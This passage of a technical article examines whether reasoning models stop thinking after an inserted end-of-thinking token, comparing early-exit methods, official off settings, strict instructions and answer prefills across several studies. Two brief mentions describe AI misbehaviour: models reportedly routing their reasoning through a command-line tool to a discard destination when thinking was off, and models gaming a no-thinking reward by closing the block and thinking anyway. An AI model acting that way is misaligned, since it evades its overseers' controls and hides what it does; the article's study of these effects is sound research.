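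Koh and colleagues estimated the number of such cases by searching the answering phases for "Wait". With DEER, 219 of the 14B model's responses contained the word. Of these, 165 had a second end-of-thinking token, 13 finished without one, and 41 hit the token limit without one. The paper concludes that the regeneration rate misses few cases, because responses that contained "Wait" and finished without a second token made up at most 4.3% of the total for any model and method. But this figure leaves out the responses that hit the limit, where the model may have been reasoning the longest. Including them, a quarter of the 14B model's responses with "Wait" had no second token.

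A model can keep reasoning in the answering phase without producing "Wait" or a second end-of-thinking token, for example by deriving its answer step by step without hesitating. The two signs also don't always appear in the same responses. With DEER on the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 29 responses contained "Wait" in the answering phase and 10 had a regenerated end-of-thinking token, but no response had both.

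## Which models stop, and how many tokens are saved?

Most of the examples so far come from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which both resume reasoning fairly often after an early exit. Some other models rarely write a second end-of-thinking token. Koh and colleagues ran the same tests on four models, so the models can be compared directly. Their figures also show how many tokens an early exit saves once the answering phase is included.

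Two of the four models, R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-14B, are DeepSeek's distilled models. Qwen3-14B is a hybrid model, and QwQ-32B learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. All four came out in the first half of 2025. I know of no test of inserting only the end-of-thinking token on an open-weight model from 2026. The closest is Lei and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but they turned thinking off through the model's official setting and, in one condition, also prefilled the start of an answer.

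### Four models side by side

Each model answered the same 2,087 questions with normal thinking, with an empty, closed thinking block ("skipped" in the table), with DEER, and with DynaSoR. The totals and savings in the last two columns are calculated from the published token counts.

| Model | Thinking | Responses with a regenerated token | Accuracy | Thinking tokens | Answering tokens | Total | Saved |
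|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Normal | 0% | 51.7% | 5,635 | 769 | 6,404 | |
| | Skipped | 3.4% | 33.1% | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 67% |
| | DEER | 2.2% | 42.5% | 4,157 | 1,059 | 5,216 | 19% |
| | DynaSoR | 2.5% | 43.2% | 2,947 | 1,127 | 4,074 | 36% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Normal | 0% | 76.9% | 4,156 | 547 | 4,703 | |
| | Skipped | 0% | 57.7% | 0 | 1,004 | 1,004 | 79% |
| | DEER | 16.3% | 73.3% | 3,262 | 1,252 | 4,514 | 4% |
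| | DynaSoR | 28.4% | 74.0% | 2,284 | 1,761 | 4,045 | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | Normal | 0% | 83.5% | 5,510 | 822 | 6,332 | |
| | Skipped | 0% | 67.2% | 0 | 2,903 | 2,903 | 54% |
| | DEER | 1.3% | 82.9% | 3,743 | 917 | 4,660 | 26% |
| | DynaSoR | 2.8% | 73.3% | 2,004 | 1,786 | 3,790 | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | Normal | 0% | 83.1% | 4,868 | 636 | 5,504 | |
| | Skipped | 60.3% | 79.7% | 0 | 4,794 | 4,794 | 13% |
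| | DEER | 33.9% | 83.2% | 2,707 | 2,282 | 4,989 | 9% |
| | DynaSoR | 22.8% | 84.2% | 2,092 | 2,055 | 4,147 | 25% |

Skipping the thinking reduced token use by 54% to 79% in three of the models, but it also lowered their accuracy by 16 to 19 points. R1-Distill-14B's output shrank by a factor of 4.7, within the two- to fivefold range that Ma and colleagues measured on the larger distilled model. QwQ-32B lost only 3.4 points and its output shrank by 13%, because it mostly reasoned after the closed thinking block.

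These averages give five benchmarks equal weight, so the 30 AIME questions count as much as the 1,319 from GSM8K. Weighting every question equally instead raises DEER's token savings on R1-Distill-14B from 4% to about 25% and lowers the regeneration rate from 16.3% to 8.5%. An operator whose users mostly ask easy questions could save much more than the table shows.

### How much of the saving survives

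Let $T$ be the number of thinking tokens and $A$ the number of answering tokens, with subscript 0 for normal thinking and 1 for early exit. The net saving is

$$(T_0 - T_1) - (A_1 - A_0).$$

With DEER, QwQ-32B wrote 2,161 fewer thinking tokens but 1,646 more answering tokens, a net saving of 515. The 44% cut in thinking therefore reduced total output by only 9%. R1-Distill-14B lost a similar share of its saving, with 894 fewer thinking tokens and 705 more answering tokens. Qwen3-14B wrote only 95 more answering tokens, so it kept nearly all of the saving from the 1,767 thinking tokens that DEER removed.

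The 14B distilled model's remaining saving is 189 tokens per question, but DEER's trial answers could use up most or all of it if the published thinking counts leave them out. In this experiment DEER could prompt the model for up to ten trial answers per question, each up to 30 tokens long on MATH500 and 20 on most other benchmarks. The software deletes these answers, but the model still has to generate them.

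DynaSoR removed more of the thinking and saved more overall. It saved 25% of tokens with QwQ-32B at no loss of accuracy, and 40% with Qwen3-14B, though accuracy there fell by ten points. Koh and colleagues suggest that resumed reasoning partly makes up for what an early exit removes, which would help explain the difference. When DynaSoR stopped QwQ-32B too early, the model could often continue and still reach the right answer. Qwen3-14B seldom wrote a second end-of-thinking token, so stopping it too early may have done more harm.

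### When the total grows

The average answering phase was longer than normal in all eight combinations of model and early-exit method, but the average total response length did not increase in any of them. A response can resume its reasoning and still be shorter overall, as in the divisor example, where it was about a quarter shorter than the uninterrupted response.

The total did grow on some individual benchmarks. The next table shows the averages for R1-Distill-14B with DEER.

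| Benchmark | Total, normal | Total, DEER | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,342 | 784 | −42% |
| MATH500 | 3,455 | 2,499 | −28% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5,415 | 5,020 | −7% |
| AMC 2023 | 4,696 | 4,782 | +2% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,607 | 9,484 | +10% |

On the AIME, DEER removed 1,142 thinking tokens per question, but the answering phase grew by 2,019 tokens. Only eight of the 30 responses contained a second end-of-thinking token. The other 22 still averaged 2,408 answering tokens, about twice the normal length, so counting second end-of-thinking tokens would miss much of the increase.

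Part of this growth may come from how Koh and colleagues ran the experiment. They set a separate limit for the answering phase, which let some answers run longer than the original methods would allow. With DEER's original software, the AIME total was 9,001 tokens, still above normal. DynaSoR also exceeded the normal total on the AIME and AMC in the main experiment, but not with the original software. The samples are also small. The 10% increase on the AIME amounts to about 26,000 tokens over 30 responses, so a few very long answers could account for all of it.

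Skipping the thinking can also lengthen responses. With QwQ-32B, it reduced the total from 3,908 to 3,038 tokens on MATH500 and from 6,429 to 3,451 on GPQA-Diamond. But the average totals for the other three benchmarks add up to 17,183 tokens with normal thinking and 17,482 with the thinking skipped, so skipping it must have made responses longer on at least one of them.

Liu and colleagues found larger increases when they stopped the thinking at half its usual length and inserted the end-of-thinking token. They tested three models on four benchmarks, and the total grew in three of the 12 cases:

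| Model and benchmark | Tokens, normal | Tokens, thinking halved | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, thinking halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, MATH500 | 4,537 | 4,938 | 88.5% | 81.0% |
| R1-Distill-32B, LiveBench coding | 6,777 | 10,103 | 60.2% | 54.7% |
| R1-Distill-14B, LiveBench coding | 6,871 | 9,245 | 54.7% | 46.9% |

In these three cases, cutting the thinking short made the responses both longer and less accurate. Liu and colleagues say only that the effect on length varies unpredictably. The responses may have grown because the models repeated themselves until they reached the 20,000-token limit, or because they resumed reasoning. QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, produced 40% less output on the same coding questions, so the two distilled models had more trouble with the early exit here.

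### Do distilled models stop at the token?

That coding result fits poorly with a rule that Liu and colleagues proposed in the same paper. Under the rule, distilled models stop reasoning as soon as they reach the end-of-thinking token, whatever the thinking block contains, while models trained by reinforcement learning continue until they judge that they have reasoned enough.

To test this, the researchers took 100 questions each from GSM8K and MATH500. Four ordinary Qwen models of increasing ability wrote key points for solving each question, without calculations or a final answer. The researchers put these key points into a closed thinking block and counted the end-of-thinking tokens that the reasoning model then wrote itself.

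QwQ-32B wrote 89 such tokens on GSM8K and 171 on MATH500 when given key points from the weakest helper, but only 44 and 89 with the strongest helper. This suggests that the quality of the supplied thoughts influenced whether it resumed reasoning. R1-Distill-14B wrote none on GSM8K and at most three on MATH500, and R1-Distill-32B wrote none at all. These counts can't be converted into regeneration rates because they count tokens rather than responses, and 171 exceeds the stated number of questions.

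A control experiment in the paper's appendix weakens the result for R1-Distill-32B. When Liu and colleagues supplied the key points without any thinking markers, the model wrote no end-of-thinking tokens on GSM8K and at most 12 on MATH500. Since it seldom wrote the token in this setup even without a closed thinking block, the fact that it wrote none in the main test is little evidence that the block stopped it.

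The closed block made a difference for R1-Distill-14B, but the effect depended on where the block was. Without thinking markers, the model wrote between 81 and 91 end-of-thinking tokens on GSM8K, compared with none in the main test. In the main test, the block came after the marker that ends the assistant's message, immediately before the text the model had to write. When Liu and colleagues put the block before that marker instead, the count rose from none to between 85 and 88. If the rule were right and the model always stopped at the token, the template shouldn't matter this much.

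Their count also can't detect reasoning that continues without a second end-of-thinking token. In May 2025, Zhu and colleagues repeated the claim that distilled models reliably skip their thinking, citing Liu and colleagues. For the later revision of their paper, they tested R1-Distill-14B and judged the content of each response instead of counting tokens. After its thinking block was closed, the model started thinking again on 74 of 1,319 GSM8K questions (6%), 254 of 500 MATH500 questions (51%) and 26 of 30 AIME questions (87%). On AIME, the hardest of the three benchmarks, QwQ-32B did so at nearly the same rate, on 28 of 30 questions.

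Liu and colleagues' own AIME results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. R1-Distill-14B averaged 8,215 tokens with an empty thinking block and 8,273 with normal thinking. Koh and colleagues measured only 2,250 tokens for the same model with the block closed. The gap could come from six or seven responses that got stuck and ran to Liu and colleagues' 30,000-token limit, so the high average doesn't prove that the model was reasoning. Liu and colleagues also used a compressed version of the model, which solved 31.1% of the AIME questions with normal thinking, while Koh and colleagues' version solved 60%.

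The strongest evidence against the rule comes from cutting the thinking off midway. Koh and colleagues' results fit the rule well when the thinking block was closed in advance, with R1-Distill-14B writing a second end-of-thinking token in 0% of responses and QwQ-32B in 60.3%. When DEER cut the thinking off midway, the rates were 16.3% and 33.9%. When DynaSoR did so, the distilled model wrote a second token more often than QwQ-32B (28.4% against 22.8%).

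The 14B model's training data may explain the difference. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000 samples, not all of which were long worked solutions, so the data may have included answers that followed little or no thinking. It is much less likely to have included thinking blocks that closed in the middle of an argument. This is a guess, but it fits both results without assuming that the token works as a command in distilled models.

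### Size, hybrid training and difficulty

Koh and colleagues conclude that model size alone can't explain how often a model regenerates the end-of-thinking token, and that training probably matters too. R1-Distill-14B regenerated the token much more often than R1-Distill-1.5B. The early exits removed similar shares of the two models' thinking (22% and 26% with DEER, 45% and 48% with DynaSoR), so the larger model wasn't simply losing more of its reasoning. But Qwen3-14B, which is the same size as R1-Distill-14B, rarely regenerated the token.

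Hybrid training is a better candidate explanation. Qwen3-14B learned to answer after an empty thinking block, the format of its official no-think mode, so as expected, its regeneration rate was 0% when the thinking was skipped. Its rate was also low when it was cut off midway, a situation that neither of its two modes closely resembles. Among only the responses that DEER interrupted, the average regeneration rate was 1.7% for Qwen3-14B and 22.1% for R1-Distill-14B.

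Results from Qwen3-14B can't show whether hybrid training or distillation is responsible, because Qwen distilled this hybrid model from larger ones. Qwen3-32B is more informative because Qwen trained it with reinforcement learning and also made it a hybrid. In Zhu and colleagues' revision, it started thinking again on only 30 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions (2%), compared with 349 (26%) for QwQ-32B. If reinforcement learning made models ignore the token, these two models should have behaved more alike. But they also differ in other ways, and no one has compared two models that differ only in hybrid training.

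Question difficulty affects how often a particular model resumes, as the rise from 6% to 87% for R1-Distill-14B shows, but it is less useful for explaining the differences between models. All four models in Koh and colleagues' comparison answered the same questions, and R1-Distill-1.5B, for which they were hardest, had one of the lowest regeneration rates. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the early-exit results within a single model either. With DEER, R1-Distill-14B regenerated the token in 26.7% of AIME responses but only 9.1% of responses to the graduate-level questions in GPQA-Diamond. Koh and colleagues also found no consistent difference in regeneration rates between the MATH500 questions each model could normally solve and those it couldn't.

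A model with a low regeneration rate can still be reasoning, and Qwen3-14B is the clearest example. With its thinking skipped, it never wrote a second end-of-thinking token, but its answering phase averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 after normal thinking. On the AIME it averaged 6,598 tokens, almost three times as many as R1-Distill-14B under the same conditions. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the model was following instructions when it put a long derivation in the answer. It still used 46% of its normal number of tokens, in a format its developers use to turn thinking off.

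## Do official settings for turning thinking off work better?

Official settings for turning thinking off have much the same effect on other models as the empty thinking block had on Qwen3-14B. They remove the separate thinking block, but on mathematics problems the models then nearly always work through the problem in the answer.

### How an off setting works

A chat template turns the messages of a conversation into the single string that the model continues. To turn thinking off in Qwen3, a developer passes `enable_thinking=False` to the template, which then starts the model's reply with an empty, closed thinking block. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows a prompt for a poem about the ocean with thinking on and off, and the two versions differ only in the empty block and the blank space after it. The official setting therefore works by inserting an end-of-thinking token,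 much like NoThinking without the stock sentence.

The difference comes from training. The Qwen Team fine-tuned their largest Qwen3 models partly on examples in which an empty thinking block came directly before the answer, with tasks including translation, role-play, coding and mathematics. The smaller models learned both the thinking and non-thinking modes by imitating the larger ones (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026).

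The training examples also included a flag, /no_think, in the user's message or the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation). When a user types this flag, the model should write the empty block itself. With the template argument, the software inserts the block, so it is always there.

When Qwen3's thinking reaches a limit, Qwen Team's software inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model has to give its solution now, followed by the end-of-thinking token. Qwen Team didn't train the models on reasoning cut off in this way, and reports that the ability to answer from it emerged once the models had learned both the thinking and non-thinking modes. Like budget forcing with "Final Answer:", this method adds text, so it doesn't rely on the token alone.

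The blog post *What Is Reasoning* describes an even simpler switch in DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek models. DwarfStar starts the reply with the opening thinking marker when thinking is on and with the end-of-thinking token when it is off. Recent open-weight models still have a switch. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists on and off settings for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

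An effort setting makes thinking more or less likely but, unlike an off setting, doesn't close the thinking block or fix its contents in advance. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, the effort setting is a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". GPT-OSS learned in training to reason less after that line, but it can still open or skip its reasoning channel, its equivalent of a thinking block, in each response. For DeepSeek at maximum effort, DwarfStar adds a paragraph to the system prompt telling the model to think very thoroughly.

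Neither kind of setting keeps reasoning out of the rest of the output. *What Is Reasoning* reports that some older models, with thinking disabled, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and sent it to a destination that discards all text. This is an anecdote without a count, but it shows that reasoning can also reappear outside the answer.

### Which commercial models have an off switch?

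Anthropic has removed the option to disable thinking from its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request to disable thinking returns an error, and so does an attempt to prefill the reply. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking* documentation, thinking can't be disabled on the earlier Fable and Mythos models either. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also reject the "disabled" value, but Sonnet 5.5 has a "between_tools" setting that turns off thinking before the reply at high effort or below. The setting's name suggests that the model can still think between tool calls.

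Users of these models can lower the effort instead. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes low effort as minimizing thinking and skipping it on simple tasks, with the model deciding for each request. Asking the model in the prompt not to think has become less effective. Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests such a line didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

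Other vendors' controls vary. In tests by Lei and colleagues, GPT-5.4 accepted a reasoning effort of "none", while the lowest level they used for Gemini-3-Flash was "minimal", which they treat as nearly off. DeepSeek provides an interface for continuing a prefilled reply, but the researchers couldn't confirm that OpenAI or Google offered one for these two models.

### Six models with thinking off

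Lei and colleagues published their study in October 2026. Besides the two closed models, they tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The yes/no questions came from BoolQ and StrategyQA, the multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and the open-ended questions, all mathematics problems, from GSM8K and MATH.

The experiment had six conditions, all of which asked for the final answer in a box:

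| Condition | Thinking | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | on | nothing |
| Thinking off | off | nothing |
| Step by step | off | "Think step by step." |
| Short lead-in | off | permission for a very short lead-in, but no explanation |
| Strict instruction | off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Answer prefill | off | a reply that already begins "The answer is" and opens the box |

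The evaluation measured the answer-only rate, the visible inference rate and relevance. For the visible inference rate, GPT-5.5 judged whether a response contained an inferential step. For relevance, an embedding model turned the question and the text before the answer into vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if there is no text before the answer. Text that only paraphrases the question can score highly, so relevance doesn't establish that the model reasoned.

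The judge's labels matched those of human annotators on 98.8% of 600 responses. In 198 of these, the match was automatic because there was no text before the answer, but agreement on the other 402 was still about 98.2%. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave similar rates over the whole study. The relevance scores had a rank correlation of 0.829 with the annotators' ratings, though the responses with no text before the answer probably raised this figure too.

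The next table gives results for all responses together. The answer prefill is a special case and comes later.

| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible inference, thinking off | 5.15% | 45.57% | 99.69% |
| Visible inference, strict instruction | 0.12% | 5.39% | 62.00% |
| Relevance, thinking off | 0.047 | 0.406 | 0.854 |
| Relevance, strict instruction | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.546 |

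With thinking off, the models usually gave only an answer to yes/no questions, but they almost never did this for open-ended ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed visible inference in 99.9% of its open-ended responses. Lei and colleagues call this continued reasoning "thinking inertia" and argue that it depends more on the range of possible answers than on whether thinking is switched off.

### One question in three forms

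To test that idea, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and rewrote them as yes/no and open-ended questions. One question asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of $5\sqrt{5}$. The multiple-choice version lists 2500, 2, 50 and 25 as options, the yes/no version asks whether the answer is 50, and the open-ended version has no answer options.

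With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote out the same short derivation for all three. It called the width $w$, set

$$w^2 + (2w)^2 = 125,$$

found $w = 5$ and multiplied 5 by 10. Under the strict instruction, it replied with only "yes" to the first version and only "C" to the second. For the open-ended version it still wrote the whole derivation, although the instruction was the same.

Here are Qwen3-32B's results on the full set of rewritten questions:

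| Form | Answer only, thinking off | Visible inference, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 62.5% | 36.90% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Multiple choice | 10.5% | 86.95% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Open-ended | 0% | 90.14% | 52.6% | 40.4% |

Supplying a candidate answer clearly makes a bare reply more likely. With thinking on, accuracy fell just as sharply between these two forms, from 72.7% to 43.9%, so the low accuracy on the open-ended form has less to do with the off setting. Some of these questions are probably hard to answer in the expected format without the options.

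The experiment supports the rest of the argument less strongly. Removing the options raised visible inference by only three percentage points, whereas the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended questions in the main results was 54 points. Most of that gap probably comes from the subject matter, since MMLU includes a lot of history, law and psychology, while GSM8K and MATH contain only math.

The results for individual MMLU subjects support this explanation. All the questions are multiple choice, but with thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 100% of the sociology questions and 0% of the high-school mathematics questions. Whether a question requires calculation seems to matter at least as much as the form of the answer.

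### What a strict instruction costs

Over all open-ended responses, the strict instruction reduced visible inference from 99.69% to 62.00%. Five of the six models had thinking fully disabled, and their accuracy fell by about 15 points on average. These averages conceal two very different outcomes:

| Model | GSM8K: answer only | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: answer only | MATH: change in accuracy |
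|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

The instruction had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which kept showing their working and stayed about as accurate. The other three models often gave only an answer and made many more mistakes. Qwen3-32B's score on GSM8K fell from 93.4% to 44.4%, not far above the 37.76% that QwQ-32B scored on the questions it answered immediately after a closed thinking block.

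The 62.00% also depends heavily on the choice of models. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B answered the full benchmarks while the others answered samples, so these two supplied 61% of the open-ended responses. Under the strict instruction, the rate of visible inference was 97.78% for Qwen3-4B, 56.73% for Qwen3-32B and 98.90% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. These figures imply an average of about 18% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash.

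GPT-5.4's result is the best evidence that a model can stop reasoning on request. The answer-only check also took account of any hidden reasoning that the vendor's interface reported, so the 100% score reflects more than the visible reply. The loss of 23 to 29 points is what one would expect if the model had stopped reasoning, though it could still have done some of the calculation internally.

Gemini-3-Flash gave no answer-only responses, perhaps because its minimal setting left some reasoning active. Its accuracy rose by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 12.6 on MATH under the strict instruction. About 13% of its responses across the first five conditions had no readable boxed answer, so the instruction may have helped mainly by getting the model to finish in the required format.

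The study gives little evidence about how much accuracy models lose when thinking is turned off. Lei and colleagues limited the two smaller Qwen models to 4,096 tokens with thinking on, which is too few for many hard problems. Qwen3-32B scored 59.1% on MATH with thinking on and 72.3% with it off, most likely because it often reached the limit before it finished thinking.

### Starting the answer for the model

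The answer prefill constrains the model more than an instruction does. It starts the reply with "The answer is" and an open box, so the model should write the answer next. Lei and colleagues tested this on the three Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they added the prefill to thinking off, mean accuracy fell from 83.85% to 74.66% on yes/no questions, from 77.68% to 59.93% on multiple choice and from 83.78% to 32.76% on open-ended questions.

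The prefill didn't always end the reasoning either. On the open-ended questions, the models behaved as follows:

| Model | First answer correct | Answer only | Visible inference outside the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.60% | 1.00% | 98.90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.55% | 88.00% | 11.25% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 40.65% | 94.45% | 4.90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.25% | 58.05% | 36.70% |

Qwen3-4B nearly always gave an answer and then worked through the problem anyway. Asked whether a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, Qwen3-235B-A22B answered "yes", compared the sizes and corrected itself to "no". The researchers scored only the first answer, but across the four models, 16.6% of open-ended responses contained a later boxed answer that differed from the first. The 32.76% may therefore understate what a person would learn from reading the whole response.

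The models could also reason inside the box. For one GSM8K question, Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote "170 + 23 - 20 - 13 = 160" there. Lei and colleagues removed the first box before looking for visible inference, so a response like this can be counted as answer-only. The true amount of reasoning must therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows.

Part of the lost accuracy comes from formatting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash left the first box empty, unclosed or otherwise unreadable in about a third of its responses across all question types, and those responses scored zero. The researchers also used a newer version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, smaller samples for two of the Qwen models and different token limits, so the comparison with thinking off isn't exact. None of this is likely to explain a 51-point fall on open-ended questions.

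The prefilled answer template has its effect when the model has to continue it. When Lei and colleagues put the template at the end of the user's message instead, the models started a fresh reply, and open-ended accuracy and visible inference returned to roughly their levels with thinking off.

### Is a worked solution a failure?

An off setting may guarantee only that the response has no separate thinking block. By that standard, most of the 99.69% are not failures. In the plain thinking-off condition, the models had instructions to put the final answer in a box but none to leave out their working. A model that solves a mathematics problem in a few lines before boxing the result has done what most users would want.

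One of Qwen3-4B's responses on MATH rewrites 4 as $2^2$, equates two exponents and reaches the answer in 84 words. The visible inference rate counts a solution like this the same way as renewed deliberation.

The step-by-step condition also suggests that the models were giving ordinary worked solutions. For Qwen3-32B with thinking off, adding "Think step by step" raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.2% on GSM8K and from 72.3% to 72.5% on MATH. The gains were small because the model was already writing out its steps. On yes/no questions, where it usually gave only the answer, the same request brought back a good deal of visible reasoning.

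Qwen3's training may also have taught it to show steps when thinking is turned off. Qwen Team's no-think examples included mathematics and coding, and a good answer to a mathematics problem usually shows some steps. If the answers in those examples did too, Qwen3 learned to write a short derivation after an empty thinking block, and the off setting works as its developers intended.

This defence doesn't apply to the strict instruction, which explicitly rules out reasoning. Qwen3-235B-A22B disobeyed it by showing its working in 98.90% of open-ended responses. Disobeying helped its accuracy, as the losses of the more compliant models show. But a user who needs a bare answer to a mathematics problem, for instance because another program will read it, can hardly ever get one from this model by asking. The instruction worked much better on other kinds of question, with the model giving a bare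 answer to nearly all the yes/no questions and to 90.4% of the MMLU questions.

### The same problem in models that read images

A better test of an off setting would count only text that belongs in a thinking block. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test for models that answer questions about images. A judge model checks responses for reasoning leakage in the form of self-correction, wavering, draft analysis or first-person narration such as "let me check". For example, it counts as leakage if a model describes an object as facing left, looks again and decides that it faces right. A polished explanation that derives the direction in numbered steps doesn't count.

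The researchers ran 25 models with thinking on and off on 2,415 prompts. With thinking on, they judged only the final answer and ignored the separate reasoning. Every model leaked more with thinking off, though the amounts varied enormously:

| Model | Leakage, thinking off | Leakage, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47.39% | 0.13% | 66.47% | 73.19% |
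| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.44% | 2.94% | 59.07% | 64.05% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.28% | 3.98% | 67.07% | 72.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.93% | 1.93% | 61.12% | 67.70% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 4.51% | 2.09% | 66.85% | 72.98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.20% | 0.00% | 60.66% | 69.54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29% | 0.00% | 59.20% | 74.90% |

These rates are far below 99.69%, even though Wang and colleagues chose their prompts to provoke failures. A stricter definition of reasoning accounts for part of the difference, and many of the prompts ask what is in a picture, which may need little reasoning. Still, tidy worked solutions can't fully explain the higher rates, because the judge found text that reads like a draft in nearly half of Kimi-K2.6's responses with thinking off.

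Wang and colleagues built the benchmark by looking for bad responses, especially from models with thinking off, and then collecting similar prompts. This makes the leakage rates in the table higher than they would be in everyday use, and probably widens the gap between thinking on and thinking off. The definition of leakage is also broad enough to include phrases like "let us first look at" even when an orderly explanation follows. The judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, was one of the models with the lowest rates, although several candidate judges agreed closely with human labels for this kind of failure.

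Larger models didn't consistently leak less. Within the Qwen3.5 family, leakage with thinking off was 28.24% for the 4B model, 23.44% for the 27B model and 25.71% for the 397B model. Training is a more promising explanation than size, but it can also increase leakage. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) cites earlier work in which models earned the reward for not thinking by closing the thinking block and then thinking anyway.

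The models that leaked least also tended to lose the most accuracy when thinking was off. The five of the 25 models with leakage below 10% lost an average of 11.5 points, compared with 4.9 for the other 20. GPT-5.5 had the lowest leakage and the largest loss, 15.7 points. All five come from OpenAI or ByteDance, so the pattern may instead arise because those companies' models gain more from thinking. But under the strict instruction, too, the models that most often left out their working made the most additional mistakes.

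## What inside the model decides whether the token takes effect?

After an end-of-thinking token is inserted, a model can answer one question immediately but reason for thousands more tokens on the next, even with the same prompt and settings. Researchers have proposed several internal mechanisms to explain this difference, most of which involve attention.

### Attention

While a language model processes a text, it keeps an internal state for every token, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For the token at position $i$, a head calculates a score $s_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ up to $i$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

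$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{i,k}}}.$$

The head then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The other main part of a layer, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. So once any text follows the end-of-thinking token, even a line break, the token can directly affect what the model writes only through attention.

A researcher can record the attention weights and compare responses that stopped with responses that didn't. This comparison shows only correlation, and a token with a large attention weight may still have little effect on the output. Changing the attention weights or the text and running the model again gives causal evidence, though only about that change.

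### Readiness to stop

In a May 2025 study, Zhu and colleagues measured how likely QwQ-32B was to close the thinking block itself. They gave the model the question, the opening marker and the stock sentence saying that the thinking was finished, then calculated the probability that the end-of-thinking token would come next. The table groups the questions by what the model did after the block was closed.

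| What QwQ-32B did | GSM8K | MATH500 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 78.64% | 73.21% | 78.04% |
| Thought again and wrote a second end-of-thinking token | 73.46% | 67.71% | 70.12% |
| Thought again without a second token | 70.72% | 74.64% | 70.87% |

Pooling the benchmarks accounts for part of the gap of about eight points in the last column. Most of the immediate answers came from GSM8K, where probabilities were generally higher, and most of the second-token cases came from MATH500. Within each benchmark, the gap between these two groups is a little over five points. The MATH500 figure in the last row is based on three responses.

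The end-of-thinking token was the most probable next token in every group. With the greedy decoding that Zhu and colleagues used, QwQ-32B would have ended the thinking block itself at that point, even on the questions where it then resumed reasoning. The resumed reasoning therefore can't be explained simply by the software forcing the token on a model that would have written something else. It is unclear how well the probability predicts what happens on an individual question, because the published figures are averages.

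Zhu and colleagues suggest that high confidence may be necessary for skipping the reasoning. But they only observed the probability and didn't change it, so a hard question could lower the probability and separately make further reasoning more likely. Difficulty could also explain their finding that the model's immediate answers were more often correct when its confidence was higher.

Engineers can use this kind of readiness as a stopping rule without knowing what causes it. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes software that compares two probabilities at the end of each sentence, that of the end-of-thinking token and that of the most probable other token. It inserts the end-of-thinking token when

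$$\log \frac{p(\text{most probable other token})}{p(\text{end-of-thinking token})} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 the left side is about 0.29, so a threshold of 0.5 would end the thinking. Counting regenerated tokens at different thresholds would be a direct test of whether readiness matters.

### Differences before the first word

Zhu and colleagues also recorded the output of attention in each of QwQ-32B's 64 layers just before the first word of the answering phase. To measure how far apart the immediate answers lay from the cases with a second end-of-thinking token, they used the Davies-Bouldin index,

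$$DB = \frac{S_1 + S_2}{D_{1,2}},$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the average spreads within the two groups and $D_{1,2}$ is the distance between their centres. A lower value means a clearer separation. The index fell sharply around layer 5 on both benchmarks and stayed low in the later layers. On GSM8K, many of the responses that resumed thinking without a second token lay among those that had one, which suggests that the missing token is more a detail of format than a separate kind of behaviour.

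These measurements show that information about what the model will do is present before it writes anything. But the prompts differed only in the question, so the two groups may be separate because one contains harder or longer questions. The measurements also don't show that layer 5 determines the behaviour.

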